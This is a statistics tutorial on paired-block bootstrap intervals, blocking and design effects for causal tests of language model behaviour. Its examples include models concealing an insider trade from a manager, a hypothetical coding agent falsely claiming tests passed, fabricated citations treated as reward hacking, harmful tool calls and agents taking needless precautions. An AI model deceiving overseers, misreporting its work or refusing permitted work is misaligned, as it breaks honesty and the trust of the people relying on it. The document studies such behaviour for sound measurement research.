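# Paired-block bootstrap and minimum relevant effect sizes in causal tests of language model behaviour

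## What a causal test of a language model measures

In experiments on language models, the paired-block bootstrap estimates a range of uncertainty around a measured change in behaviour by repeatedly resampling matched groups of runs from the data. The minimum relevant effect is the smallest change that would matter for the question being studied, and the experimenter writes it down before seeing any results. The experimenter then compares the range with this threshold to judge whether the change is large enough to matter.

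A causal test changes one thing about a language model or its surroundings and counts how often some behaviour then occurs. The change, called the intervention, can be a sentence in the prompt, a tool that the model may call, the reward in a training run, or a pattern of activity inside the network. Runs with the change form the intervention arm, and runs without it form the control arm. In the simplest case the outcome is binary, so each run scores 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not.

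A causal test can show that an intervention changes a model's behaviour without showing how. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example in which two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played an automated trading system that had bought shares on an insider tip and had to answer its manager's question about the trade. The prompts differed only in one sentence about the manager, Amy. In one arm it stated that she knew nothing beyond the report, and in the other that she had already seen the tip. Gemma's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher when Amy was uninformed than when she had seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Since the rest of the prompt was the same, the sentence about Amy caused the gap. Shkolnikov leaves open whether either model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied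 the role and the circumstances.

### Why two runs of the same prompt can differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder uses these to pick one token, usually by a random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next actions. Its scores give a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request. With the same model and prompt, about one run in fifty therefore starts with a denial. Because an agent calls tools and reads what they return, one different token can lead to a different tool call and result, which can change the rest of the run.

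The rate of a behaviour depends on both the model's scores and the decoder's sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. In the toy example, the chance of a denial is 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and 7.9% at temperature 2. Some samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. When Shkolnikov asked the two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log, the sampler could produce the false answer in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the other states, the sampler excluded the false answer even if the model gave it some probability.

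Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, which removes deliberate random sampling but little of the other variation. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch can affect how the arithmetic is rounded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this alone may produce two different completions when a user sends the same prompt twice, and that a provider may also change the model version without changing its name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical variation and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, controls only the sampling. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page or a database can still change between runs.

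### Risk and risk difference

Since one run is partly luck, the quantity of interest is a probability. Let *s* stand for a scenario (a task, a conversation, a patient's case) and let *a* be the arm, 1 for intervention and 0 for control. Write Y(s, a) for the outcome that a run of scenario *s* would have in arm *a*. Statisticians call Y(s, 1) and Y(s, 0) potential outcomes: both belong to the scenario before anyone runs anything. In medicine a patient takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome stays unknown. An experimenter with a language model can run the same scenario in both arms, although each run still has its own random draws, which is why the definition goes through probabilities:

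p(s, a) = probability that Y(s, a) = 1

risk in arm a = average of p(s, a) over the population of scenarios

risk difference = risk in arm 1 − risk in arm 0 = average of [p(s, 1) − p(s, 0)]

"Risk" is a neutral statistical term; the behaviour may be harmless or even desirable. The experimenter estimates each risk as the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

A risk difference has a fixed meaning only for a specified population. The 33 points for Gemma above is the average of a 59-point effect when the question to the model was framed positively and an 8-point effect when it was framed negatively. For Qwen, the two effects were 25 points and 1 point. A test that used only positively framed questions would have produced an estimate nearly twice as large as the average, which would have been correct for that narrower population.

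A small invented test will serve for the worked numbers from here on. An experimenter has 60 coding tasks and runs an agent on each task twice. The intervention arm adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the deadline is an hour away, while the control arm has a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. The behaviour is a final report that claims the tests passed when the agent never ran them. Each task gives one matched pair of runs:

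| | Control run shows the behaviour | Control run does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intervention run shows the behaviour** | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| **Intervention run does not** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 15 | 45 | 60 |

The risk is 27/60 (45%) in the intervention arm and 15/60 (25%) in the control arm, so the risk difference is +20 percentage points. The pairs whose runs disagree give the same figure, (15 − 3)/60 = 0.20, because the 42 pairs whose runs agree add equally to both arms and cancel.

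The evidence for an effect is the uneven split, 15 against 3, among the discordant pairs, which are pairs whose two runs disagree. The 15 pairs do not show that the deadline sentence caused a false report on 15 tasks, because runs can also disagree by chance. If every task had a 25% risk of a false report in both arms, the sentence would have no effect, but 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of pairs would still disagree, or 22 to 23 of the 60.

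### What has to stay the same

The risk difference is causal if every influence on the outcome other than the intervention is either the same in both arms or varies independently of the arm. These influences include the model version, the sampling settings, the rest of the prompt, the available tools, any documents or memory that the system retrieves, the agent program's rules for parsing output and retrying, and the state of files and databases. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the assembled prompt and using snapshots or recordings in place of live tools. The experimenter cannot control a provider's batching, but alternating the runs of the two arms helps, because a slow drift or a silent model update then affects both. Runs must also leave nothing behind that a later run could read, such as a shared file or a memory entry.

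Holding a consequence of the intervention fixed can remove part of the effect under study. If the deadline sentence makes the agent write less code, and less code leads to more false reports, then the sentence increases false reports partly by reducing the amount of code. An experimenter who forced the amount of code to be equal with and without the sentence would remove that part of the effect.

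Outcomes must also be measured the same way in both arms, which is easy to overlook when a program does the scoring. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), once with a neutral prompt and once with a request for at least two citations. Each answer was scored for whether it contained a fabricated citation. One scoring step accepted certain citations as real without review, and it missed more fabrications in the arm that asked for citations. As a result, the request appeared to raise the fabrication rate by only 25.5 percentage points in checkpoints with post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Rescoring the same answers after correcting the error gave a rise of 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%.

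Dropping runs can also distort the comparison between arms. Naboulsi scored answers without citations as 0 and kept them in the analysis. The prompt affects how many answers include a citation, so dropping those without one would have left different questions in each arm.

### The control arm

Changing a prompt's meaning also changes its wording. Swapping "he" for "she" in a patient's case changes the patient's gender, but it also changes some tokens, and models react to changed tokens even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology. A single value of the variable ("the patient is a woman") can be worded in many ways, and the variable's effect is well defined only if all of them would give the same outcome, a condition known as treatment variation irrelevance. Language models often violate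 this condition. The paper proposes adding an arm in which the prompt changes by about as much but keeps its meaning.

One test used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. Swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence, which altered the same share of tokens, changed it in 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04).

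Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models' answers change with a patient's gender and writing style. They compared four kinds of edit with paraphrases, using three triage questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for "colorful" language (exclamations and intensifiers) on the smaller model and none for gender edits. The effect of paraphrasing also depended on how much text it changed. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase that edits much more or much less than the intervention is therefore a poor control.

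Repeated runs of the unedited prompt can't replace paraphrases as a baseline because they measure only sampling variation, not the effect of rewording. With ten samples per prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed effects that exceeded sampling variation, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from those of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests.

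A well-documented effect was still detectable against a paraphrase control. On 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the models' log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of answering "professor" by about 0.5, clearly more than paraphrasing did. The control can still obscure real effects, because rewording a clinical text may shift its meaning a little, and the intervention's effect then has to exceed the effect of the rewording. A null result against paraphrases means that the two were indistinguishable in that data set, and the MedPerturb tests had only 100 cases each.

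The rate of changed answers in these comparisons also differs from a risk difference because it ignores direction. In the deadline example, 18 of 60 pairs disagree, so the rate of change is 30%. If those 18 pairs had split 9 and 9, the rate of change would still be 30%, but the risk difference would be zero. An intervention that shifts answers in one direction can therefore change as many answers as a paraphrase that shifts them in both. In the biographies, the gender swap changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, although the shift in log-odds was systematic. To compare an intervention with a paraphrase using risk differences, the experimenter picks one answer or behaviour in advance and compares its rate in the two arms.

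When the intervention adds a message rather than editing an existing one, the natural control is a placebo message. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on long computer-security tasks and suspected that many runs failed early because the agent confused two kinds of network service. They ran every task instance in three arms. The baseline arm received no extra message. The rescue arm received a message after the second completed command that told the agent which services used which protocol and nothing else about the solution. The placebo arm received a message at the same point, with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content. The team kept the model, agent program and command limits the same across arms, and froze both messages before the formal runs began. The baseline runs only provide context. The primary comparison is between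 rescue and placebo, which separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted by a message.

The choice of control can change the measured effect considerably. Naboulsi included an arm that asked for a thorough, multi-paragraph answer and mentioned no sources, since longer answers have more room for fabricated citations. The request for citations added 39.5 points compared with the neutral prompt and 28.4 compared with the length-matched prompt, which suggests that roughly 11 points came from the demand for length. Either comparison can be right, depending on the question. A developer who wants to know the effect of adding a line to a product's prompt should compare with the existing prompt, because users will get the effects of the line's wording as well as its meaning. A researcher who claims that models respond to the line's meaning needs the placebo or paraphrase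 control.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are common alternatives to the risk difference. The risk ratio is the intervention risk divided by the control risk. The odds ratio is the intervention odds divided by the control odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.

| Control risk | Intervention risk | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
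|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | +2 points | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 40% | 42% | +2 points | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 25% | 45% (the deadline example) | +20 points | 1.80 | 2.45 |

In the first two rows the intervention produces the same number of extra cases, 20 in every 1,000 runs, but the risk doubles in one row and rises by only a twentieth in the other. The risk difference is the useful number for someone who has to deal with the cases. It is also the easiest scale on which to specify beforehand how large an effect would matter. When the control risk is tiny, the difference alone can be misleading, because a rise from 2% to 4% may point to something that a rise from 40% to 42% does not, yet both are "+2 points". Reporting the risks with and without the intervention next to the difference solves most of this problem. The risk ratio is undefined when no control run shows the behaviour and very unstable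 when only one or two do.

Odds ratios are popular because the standard regression for binary outcomes produces them, but they are hard to interpret. Naboulsi reports one result on both scales. The request for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained checkpoints and lowered it by 8.3 points in base checkpoints, which have had no post-training, a difference of 47.8 points. The regression gives the same contrast as an odds ratio of 101.6, from which few readers would guess the difference in points. The odds ratio also depends on what the regression adjusts for: the four average rates by themselves give a ratio of about 69. In the deadline example, the odds ratio is 2.45 when calculated from the two overall rates and 15/3 = 5 when calculated from the discordant pairs. Both are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The risk difference is 20 points either way.

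### What a confidence interval means

The estimate of +20 points would have been somewhat different with 60 other coding tasks, or with the same 60 run on another day. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation. In the deadline example, redrawing the 60 pairs with replacement many times gives a 95% interval of about +7 to +33 points.

The 95% refers to the method used to compute the interval. If a laboratory repeated the entire experiment many times, each time with 60 fresh tasks from the same population and fresh runs, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true risk difference, provided the method works as intended. Any one interval either contains it or does not, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to say that the true effect has a 95% probability of lying between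 +7 and +33. The interval also does not describe individual tasks, and the deadline sentence may have no effect or the opposite effect on some of them.

More data narrow the interval, but slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many pairs. The interval is still needed when random sampling is turned off. Naboulsi generated one answer per question, prompt and checkpoint at temperature zero, but the estimates are still uncertain because the 900 questions represent a larger population of possible questions. More data cannot fix a badly chosen control arm. Even with a very narrow interval, the 39.5-point estimate would combine the effects of the request for citations and the longer answer.

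## Paired blocks: matching runs and choosing the unit

The interval of +7 to +33 points in the deadline example comes from running the same 60 tasks in both arms, which usually gives a more precise estimate than using a separate set of tasks in each. The calculation treated the tasks as independent of one another. If they are not, the interval is probably too narrow.

### The standard error of a paired difference

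Each matched pair of runs gets a score *d*, the outcome of the intervention run minus the outcome of the control run:

- *d* = +1 if only the intervention run shows the behaviour (15 pairs)
- *d* = −1 if only the control run shows it (3 pairs)
- *d* = 0 if both runs or neither run show it (42 pairs)

The mean of *d* is the risk difference, 0.20 here, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

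The standard error is the typical size of the variation in an estimate when someone repeats the whole experiment. For *n* pairs, of which *b* score +1 and *c* score −1:

variance of d = (b + c)/n − [(b − c)/n]²

standard error = √(variance of d / n)

The term (b + c)/n is the average of *d*², since +1 and −1 both square to 1. In the deadline example, the variance is 18/60 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the standard error is √(0.26/60) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from +7 to +33 percentage points. The 42 pairs whose runs agree affect the result only through *n*.

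If the experimenter had used 60 tasks in one arm and 60 unrelated tasks in the other, the standard error would be √(0.45 × 0.55/60 + 0.25 × 0.75/60), or 8.5 points, and the interval would run from +3 to +37. Reaching a standard error of 6.6 points without matching would take about 100 tasks in each arm.

McNemar's test, the classical test for matched yes-or-no outcomes, also uses the discordant pairs. If the deadline sentence had no effect on the overall rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would then have a probability of about 0.8%.

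### When pairing gains little

The variance of *d* can also be written in terms of the two arms:

variance of d = variance in intervention arm + variance in control arm − 2 × covariance

In the example, the variance of the per-task difference is 0.2475 + 0.1875 − 2 × 0.0875 = 0.26. The covariance is positive because the same tasks tend to produce false reports in both arms. Both runs produce a false report on the same 12 tasks, whereas unrelated runs with the same overall rates would do so on about 7.

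When the two runs of a pair have independent random draws, the covariance between their scores comes entirely from the scenarios. It measures how far scenarios with a high risk in one arm also have a high risk in the other. Pairing therefore doesn't reduce the standard error if all scenarios are equally risky. In the earlier case where every task had a 25% risk in both arms, the paired and unpaired formulas both give a variance of 0.375. Pairing also doesn't help if the behaviour never occurs in the control arm, because the control scores are then constant. An intervention that lowers the risk where it was high and raises it where it was low can make the covariance negative, which makes the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. The experimenter should still report the paired standard error, since the runs were matched.

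Giving both runs of a pair the same random seed often fails to increase the covariance when their prompts differ, because chance still affects the two arms differently. The sampler receives the same sequence of random numbers, but the probabilities at each step differ between the arms. The runs may choose the same tokens for a while. After the first difference, each run continues from its own text, and the fiftieth random number may pick a file name in one run and a verb in the other. Sharing a seed does no harm and helps with record-keeping, but the experimenter should estimate the correlation between the arms from the data.

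### What pairing is worth in model comparisons

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same variance to comparisons between two language models that answer the same questions. The arithmetic is the same as for two arms. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a test needs about

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / (true difference)²

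Solving the formula for the effect size gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with that probability. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points for the 60 coding tasks.

If two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their scores have a correlation of 0.30, the formula requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala warns against taking the number per arm from a calculator for unpaired samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation, which gives only 515. This shortcut counts the variance of only one arm, while a difference contains the variance of both. Kotawala proves that the shortcut gives about half the correct number whenever the models are close, and reproduced the error with three of five common formulas and software tools. It is not known whether published evaluations have made this mistake.

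Kotawala tested pairing on real data, comparing five open-weight models on four benchmarks for a total of 40 comparisons. In the median comparison, an unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). Even with pairing, for 11 of the 40 gaps, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% probability.

Kotawala also simulated five paired tests on sets of 500 independent pairs. When there was no true difference, every test had a false-positive rate within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. With a true difference chosen to give 80% power, the paired bootstrap, the standard McNemar test and one of its variants reached a median power of 79%, while two more conservative variants reached 76%. For independent yes-or-no pairs, the bootstrap therefore performs about as well as the standard McNemar test. It becomes more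 useful when outcomes have several grades or when pairs depend on one another. The simulations did not include dependent pairs, and they do not show how the tests behave with only 60 pairs.

### Why pairs are often not independent

Two pairs are dependent if they share something that affects their values of *d*. Samples from one prompt share the prompt, paraphrases and translations of a scenario share its plot, and scenarios from one template share whatever in the template makes the intervention strong or weak. A paired block keeps all such runs from both arms together.

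Repeated sampling shows what happens when an experimenter ignores this. Suppose that the variance of 0.26 in the deadline example consists of 0.10 from real differences between tasks in the effect of the deadline sentence and 0.16 from the luck of individual runs. (One run per task and arm cannot reveal this split, so the figures are invented.) With *k* runs of each task in each arm, and tasks that are otherwise unrelated:

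standard error = √[(0.10 + 0.16/k)/60]

Running each of the 60 tasks five times per arm instead of once reduces the standard error from 6.6 to 4.7 points. An experimenter who treated the resulting 300 pairs as independent would report 2.9 points. The standard error stays above 4.1 points regardless of the number of runs, because repetition does not add new tasks.

A study can also measure the same item more than once. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to propose a research test for each of 200 small groups of related papers. A judge model compared every pair of proposals within a group, giving six pairs per group and 1,200 in total. It judged each pair in both orders, for 2,400 judgments. Wang and colleagues merged the two judgments of each pair into one outcome, because counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample size.

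The 1,200 comparisons are still not independent, because the six in each group share the same papers and the same four proposals. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole groups of papers instead of single comparisons, the intervals for the four models' strengths became 11.4% to 27.0% wider. The variance therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 (the square of the width ratio), so the 1,200 comparisons carried roughly as much information as 740 to 970 independent ones. The ranking did not change in any of 10,000 resamples under either method because the gaps between the models were large, but resampling by group might have left a smaller gap too uncertain to support a ranking.

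### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate. For blocks of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of pairs in each block. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance of *d* that lies between blocks, which is also the correlation between two values of *d* from the same block. An ICC of 0 means that pairs in one block are no more alike than pairs from different blocks, and an ICC of 1 means that all pairs in a block have the same value. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

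Suppose the 60 coding tasks came from 12 families, each with five tasks written from one template, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 60 pairs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error rises from 6.6 to about 9.8 points, and the normal-approximation 95% interval widens from [7, 33] to about [1, 39]. With only 12 families, even the wider interval is probably somewhat too narrow, as discussed in a later section.

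The two parts of the variance explain the increase. Of the total of 0.26, 30% (0.078) lies between families and 0.182 within them. The variance of the estimate is 0.078/12 + 0.182/60, so the part between families shrinks only with the number of families. New templates therefore help more than further tasks from old ones:

| Design | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 families of 5 tasks | 60 | 9.8 points |
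| 12 families of 10 tasks | 120 | 9.0 points |
| 24 families of 5 tasks | 120 | 6.9 points |

The relevant ICC is that of *d*, not of the raw outcomes. A template that makes false reports common in both arms does not raise this ICC, because the high risk cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other. The ICC rises when the deadline sentence has a strong effect in some families and little in others. In this example, an ICC of 0.3 means that the families' average effects have a standard deviation of 28 points, which is large compared with the overall average of 20.

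A much smaller ICC can still matter when blocks are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, into its 14 subjects, about 859 questions each. Across nine comparisons between models adjacent in the ranking, the median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. In one comparison, an ICC of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The gap between those two models came mainly from particular subjects. Grouping by subject raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four to six of the nine.

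An ICC estimated from a dozen blocks is very uncertain and can even be negative. Resampling whole blocks doesn't require an ICC estimate, because each resample preserves the dependence within blocks. The design-effect formula is still useful for planning, when the experimenter has no data yet and wants to try several plausible ICC values.

### Choosing the block

The right block depends on the claim. The following procedure starts from the population that the claim is about:

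1. Write the claim as a sentence that names its population, such as "the deadline sentence increases false reports on coding tasks of this kind".
2. List everything that two pairs of runs might share, including templates, repositories, conversations, languages, simulated environments, models and days.
3. For each item, ask whether another laboratory testing the same claim would use the same ones or draw new ones. Items that it would draw anew are sampled, and the rest are fixed.
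4. Make the broadest sampled item the block, and keep everything beneath it together, in both arms.
5. If two sampled items cut across each other, either allow for both in the analysis or narrow the claim so that one of them becomes fixed.
6. Count the blocks before running anything. If there are only a few, collect more or make a narrower claim.

Applied to the 60 coding tasks, with the ICC of 0.3 and the share of luck assumed above, the third step leads to quite different standard errors:

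| A repetition would use | What varies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The same 60 tasks | Runs | 5.2 points |
| New tasks from the same 12 families | Runs and tasks | 5.5 points |
| New tasks from 12 new families | Runs, tasks and families | 9.8 points |

The 6.6 points from the simple paired formula match none of these rows, and would be correct only if every task came from a different family. For the claim about new tasks from the same families, the experimenter would resample tasks within each family, so that every family keeps its share of the data. Most readers will take a statement about "coding tasks" in the broadest sense, so the last row is the appropriate one for it.

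Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, followed the broad reading. They altered activity inside language models and measured how often the models then proposed harmful tool calls. The main test used 40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds, giving 800 responses per condition. They matched each response with a baseline response for the same scenario, language, system instruction and seed. To compute the intervals, they grouped related requests into families and resampled whole families, including all translations and repeated responses. The test therefore has at most 40 independent units, however many responses the models generate, and fewer if any family contains several scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and the ICC within each were 0.3, the 20 pairs per scenario would have a design effect of 6.7, and the 800 pairs would give as much information as about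 120 independent pairs.

Bonás and colleagues also split their scenarios by family, using separate families to construct, tune and test an intervention, so that a close variant of a test request could not influence the intervention. However, their intervals treat the constructed intervention as fixed, so they do not include the variation that would arise from rebuilding it with different scenarios.

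The sample can be small even when the number of responses is large. One analysis in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, each with 84 responses from two paraphrases, three framings, seven experimental cells and two models. That makes 1,680 responses, but each bootstrap resample draws 20 items and keeps all 84 responses to each.

A block should be something that a new study would sample, not just a grouping with strong correlation. Kotawala repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis with several groupings. Of nine comparisons, four were unresolved with random groups, five with half-subjects, six with whole subjects, and all nine with four groups based on question difficulty. The difficulty groups, however, came from the models' own scores, and a repeat study would not sample new difficulty levels. Resampling whole subjects suits a claim about subjects in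 general, whereas a claim about these 14 subjects in their present proportions calls for resampling questions within subjects. Kotawala presents the subject analysis as a sensitivity check, which seems right.

### Blocks of unequal size

When blocks differ in size, using the average size understates the design effect. A better approximation replaces *m* with the sum of the squared block sizes divided by the total number of pairs. If the 60 tasks came from two families of 20 and ten families of 2, the average size would still be 5, but the corrected *m* would be 840/60 = 14. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect would be 4.9 and the standard error 14.6 points, because two families would contain 40 of the 60 tasks.

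When families differ in size, the experimenter also has to choose whether to weight tasks or families equally. Suppose the effect is 10 points in the two large families and 30 points in the ten small ones. The average is 16.7 points if every task has equal weight and 26.7 if every family does. Weighting tasks equally is appropriate if the large families reflect how often such tasks occur in practice. If they are large only because some templates were easier to fill in, weighting families equally is more sensible. The experimenter needs to decide this before seeing the results, because the choice can change the estimate more than the correction for clustering changes the interval.

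### A missing run in one arm

Runs go missing when an agent crashes, a provider returns an error or a judge fails to give a usable label. If only the intervention run of a task is missing, dropping the whole pair keeps the two arms matched but restricts the analysis to tasks where both runs produced usable labels. This does not bias the estimated effect if the failures are unrelated to the arm or the behaviour. But if the deadline sentence makes an agent crash on the tasks where it would otherwise have lied, the remaining pairs will understate the effect.

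When a run is missing for a plainly external reason, such as a network failure, the experimenter can rerun both members of the pair under a rule fixed in advance. A failure that the intervention might have caused is better treated as an outcome with its own score. For other missing runs, a simple check is to fill in the most and least favourable values. If 6 of the 60 intervention runs were missing, scoring them all as 0 and then all as 1 would give estimates 10 percentage points apart. A conclusion that holds under both estimates does not depend on why the runs are missing.

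When the behaviour is harmful, judges may refuse to assess the worst responses. Bonás and colleagues left such responses unlabelled, because counting them as safe would have made a dangerous arm look better. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, simulated a social platform and kept an agent's previous opinion whenever the program could not read its post. This pulls measured changes of opinion towards zero, but it happened in at most 0.26% of posts, too few to matter much.

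Larger losses of pairs should be explained next to the result. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can keep a small reward or pay to look up a safety fact that helps another agent. One comparison of high and low look-up costs has 225 matched pairs for four of the five models but only 184 for Muse Spark 1.1. The estimated effect for Muse is −3.8 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +1.1. With no assumptions about the 41 missing pairs, the average effect over all 225 could be anywhere from about −21 to +15 points. Those extremes are unlikely, but the published interval covers only the remaining pairs.

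### Crossed factors

Factors are nested when one contains the other, as a family contains its tasks. They are crossed when each level of one appears with several levels of the other. In PRISM, scenario and language are crossed because every scenario appears in the same five languages. If the claim is about those five languages, language is a fixed factor, and a block can hold all five versions of a scenario.

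Sometimes both factors are samples. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents take unnecessary precautions. It has 200 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in a pair differ only in one fact that determines whether a precaution is needed. The pairs come from 50 code repositories, four from each, and cover 44 kinds of situation, such as files that can easily be regenerated or checks that another system already performs. Every situation occurs in at least two tasks. Two pairs can therefore share a repository or a situation. Using repositories as blocks ignores the similarity between pairs from different repositories that present the same situation.

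For a claim about new repositories and new situations, the standard correction combines three variances:

variance = variance with repositories as blocks + variance with situations as blocks − variance with each pair on its own

The subtraction prevents the variation of individual pairs from counting twice. This simple form of the formula requires that no two pairs share both a repository and a situation. The benchmark meets this condition because the four pairs from each repository concern different ways of handling risk, and each situation belongs to only one of these ways. If the claim is limited to the 44 listed situations, repositories alone can serve as blocks.

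### Models as fixed or sampled

The set of models is usually fixed. An experimenter who tests four named models and makes claims only about those four keeps all of them in each scenario's block and reports the effect for each model. To make a claim about language models in general, the experimenter has to treat the model as a sampled unit, with a sample size of four. That sample is rarely random, because experimenters choose models that are popular, affordable or easy to run.

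Usman and Williamson show how much the choice of unit can matter. In each trial, 12 agents running on the same model write posts about a policy topic, vote on one another's posts and update their opinions over six rounds. A block is one combination of model, topic and seed, and contains one trial under each of four conditions. The study has 64 blocks from four smaller models and 48 from three larger ones. The confirmatory trials contain more than 35,000 posts, but Usman and Williamson never use posts as the unit of analysis. Agents react to what others have written, so posts within a trial are not independent.

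Treating the 64 blocks as interchangeable is harder to justify for broad claims, because they cross four models, four topics and four seeds, and 16 blocks share each model. Showing agents a feed of popular posts lowered the share of agents on a designated side who stayed there by 3.9 points (interval 1.6 to 6.8). The fall was 12.5 points for Qwen 3.5 4B and zero for Gemma 4 E4B. Since the four models have equal weight, Qwen alone accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.9 points. An interval for models in general, computed from the four model averages, would include zero. Usman and Williamson accordingly describe the effect as dependent on the model and state that their blocks are not 112 independent platforms.

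The finding that the feed makes the agents' wording more similar is better supported. The effect was positive for three of the four smaller models, all three larger ones and all four topics in both groups. With so few models and topics, this agreement across them is better evidence that the effect generalises than the pooled interval is.

### Outer replicates

Some experiments repeat the entire procedure with different seeds. Each repetition, called an outer replicate, contains many episodes. If the claim is that a result would recur in a new repetition, the outer replicate is the broadest sampled unit. Malenfant ran three outer replicates, each with 15 episodes per payoff setting. Raising the cost of looking up the safety fact from 0 to 0.40 lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup rate by 26.7 points, with an interval from 20.9 to 32.9.

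That comparison has 225 matched pairs, each with the same replicate and episode number in both arms. With 45 decisions per setting, 225 pairs correspond to five payoff settings, so the same 45 positions recur in each setting. For a related set of estimates, the payoff levels at which models switch to looking up the fact, Malenfant resampled both replicates and episodes. This matches the structure of the data, but resampling three replicates can produce only ten combinations, too few to show how much results vary between replicates. In such cases, reporting the three estimates separately is more informative, with the interval interpreted as describing variation across episodes within those replicates.

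### The block bootstrap for time series

In statistics, "block bootstrap" often refers to a different method for a single series of measurements over time. An analyst with 600 days of error rates from a deployed model might cut the series into stretches of 20 consecutive days, resample the stretches and join them into new series. Keeping consecutive days together preserves the similarity between neighbouring days. The analyst has to choose the length of the stretches because nothing in the data marks where one ends.

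In the paired-block bootstrap, the blocks come from the design of the experiment, as the 12 coding families do, and their order doesn't affect the result. The time-series method would suit a log of one agent working continuously for months, where an earlier mistake can affect later work. If an experimenter runs matched arms over several weeks, the day can serve as a block as long as each day contains runs from both arms.

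The term "pairs cluster bootstrap", which appears in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, can also mislead. In regression, each "pair" is an outcome and its predictors, which stay together when the analyst draws a cluster. The pairs need not be matched runs from two arms.

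## The percentile bootstrap, step by step

A confidence interval describes how an estimate would vary if a laboratory repeated the experiment with new tasks, but the laboratory has only one set of results. The bootstrap approximates this variation by treating the observed blocks as if they were the population and drawing new samples from them.

### Why resampling works

*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the method. We don't know how common each kind of block is in the population, so Efron estimates it from the sample by giving each of the *n* observed blocks a probability of 1/*n*. A computer can draw repeatedly from this estimated population, and the spread of the results approximates the spread that repeated experiments would show. The approximation would be exact if the population had the same make-up as the sample. Efron argues that a sensible method should at least get this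 case right, because the sample lies near the centre of the populations that could plausibly have produced it.

Efron's simplest example is a single proportion. In the deadline example, 27 of the 60 intervention runs contain a false report. If a computer draws 60 of these outcomes with replacement, each draw has a 45% chance of being a false report. The proportion in the resample then has a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55/60), or 6.4 percentage points, which is the textbook standard error of a proportion. For the 60 matched pairs, the bootstrap gives the same standard error as the paired formula, 6.6 points.

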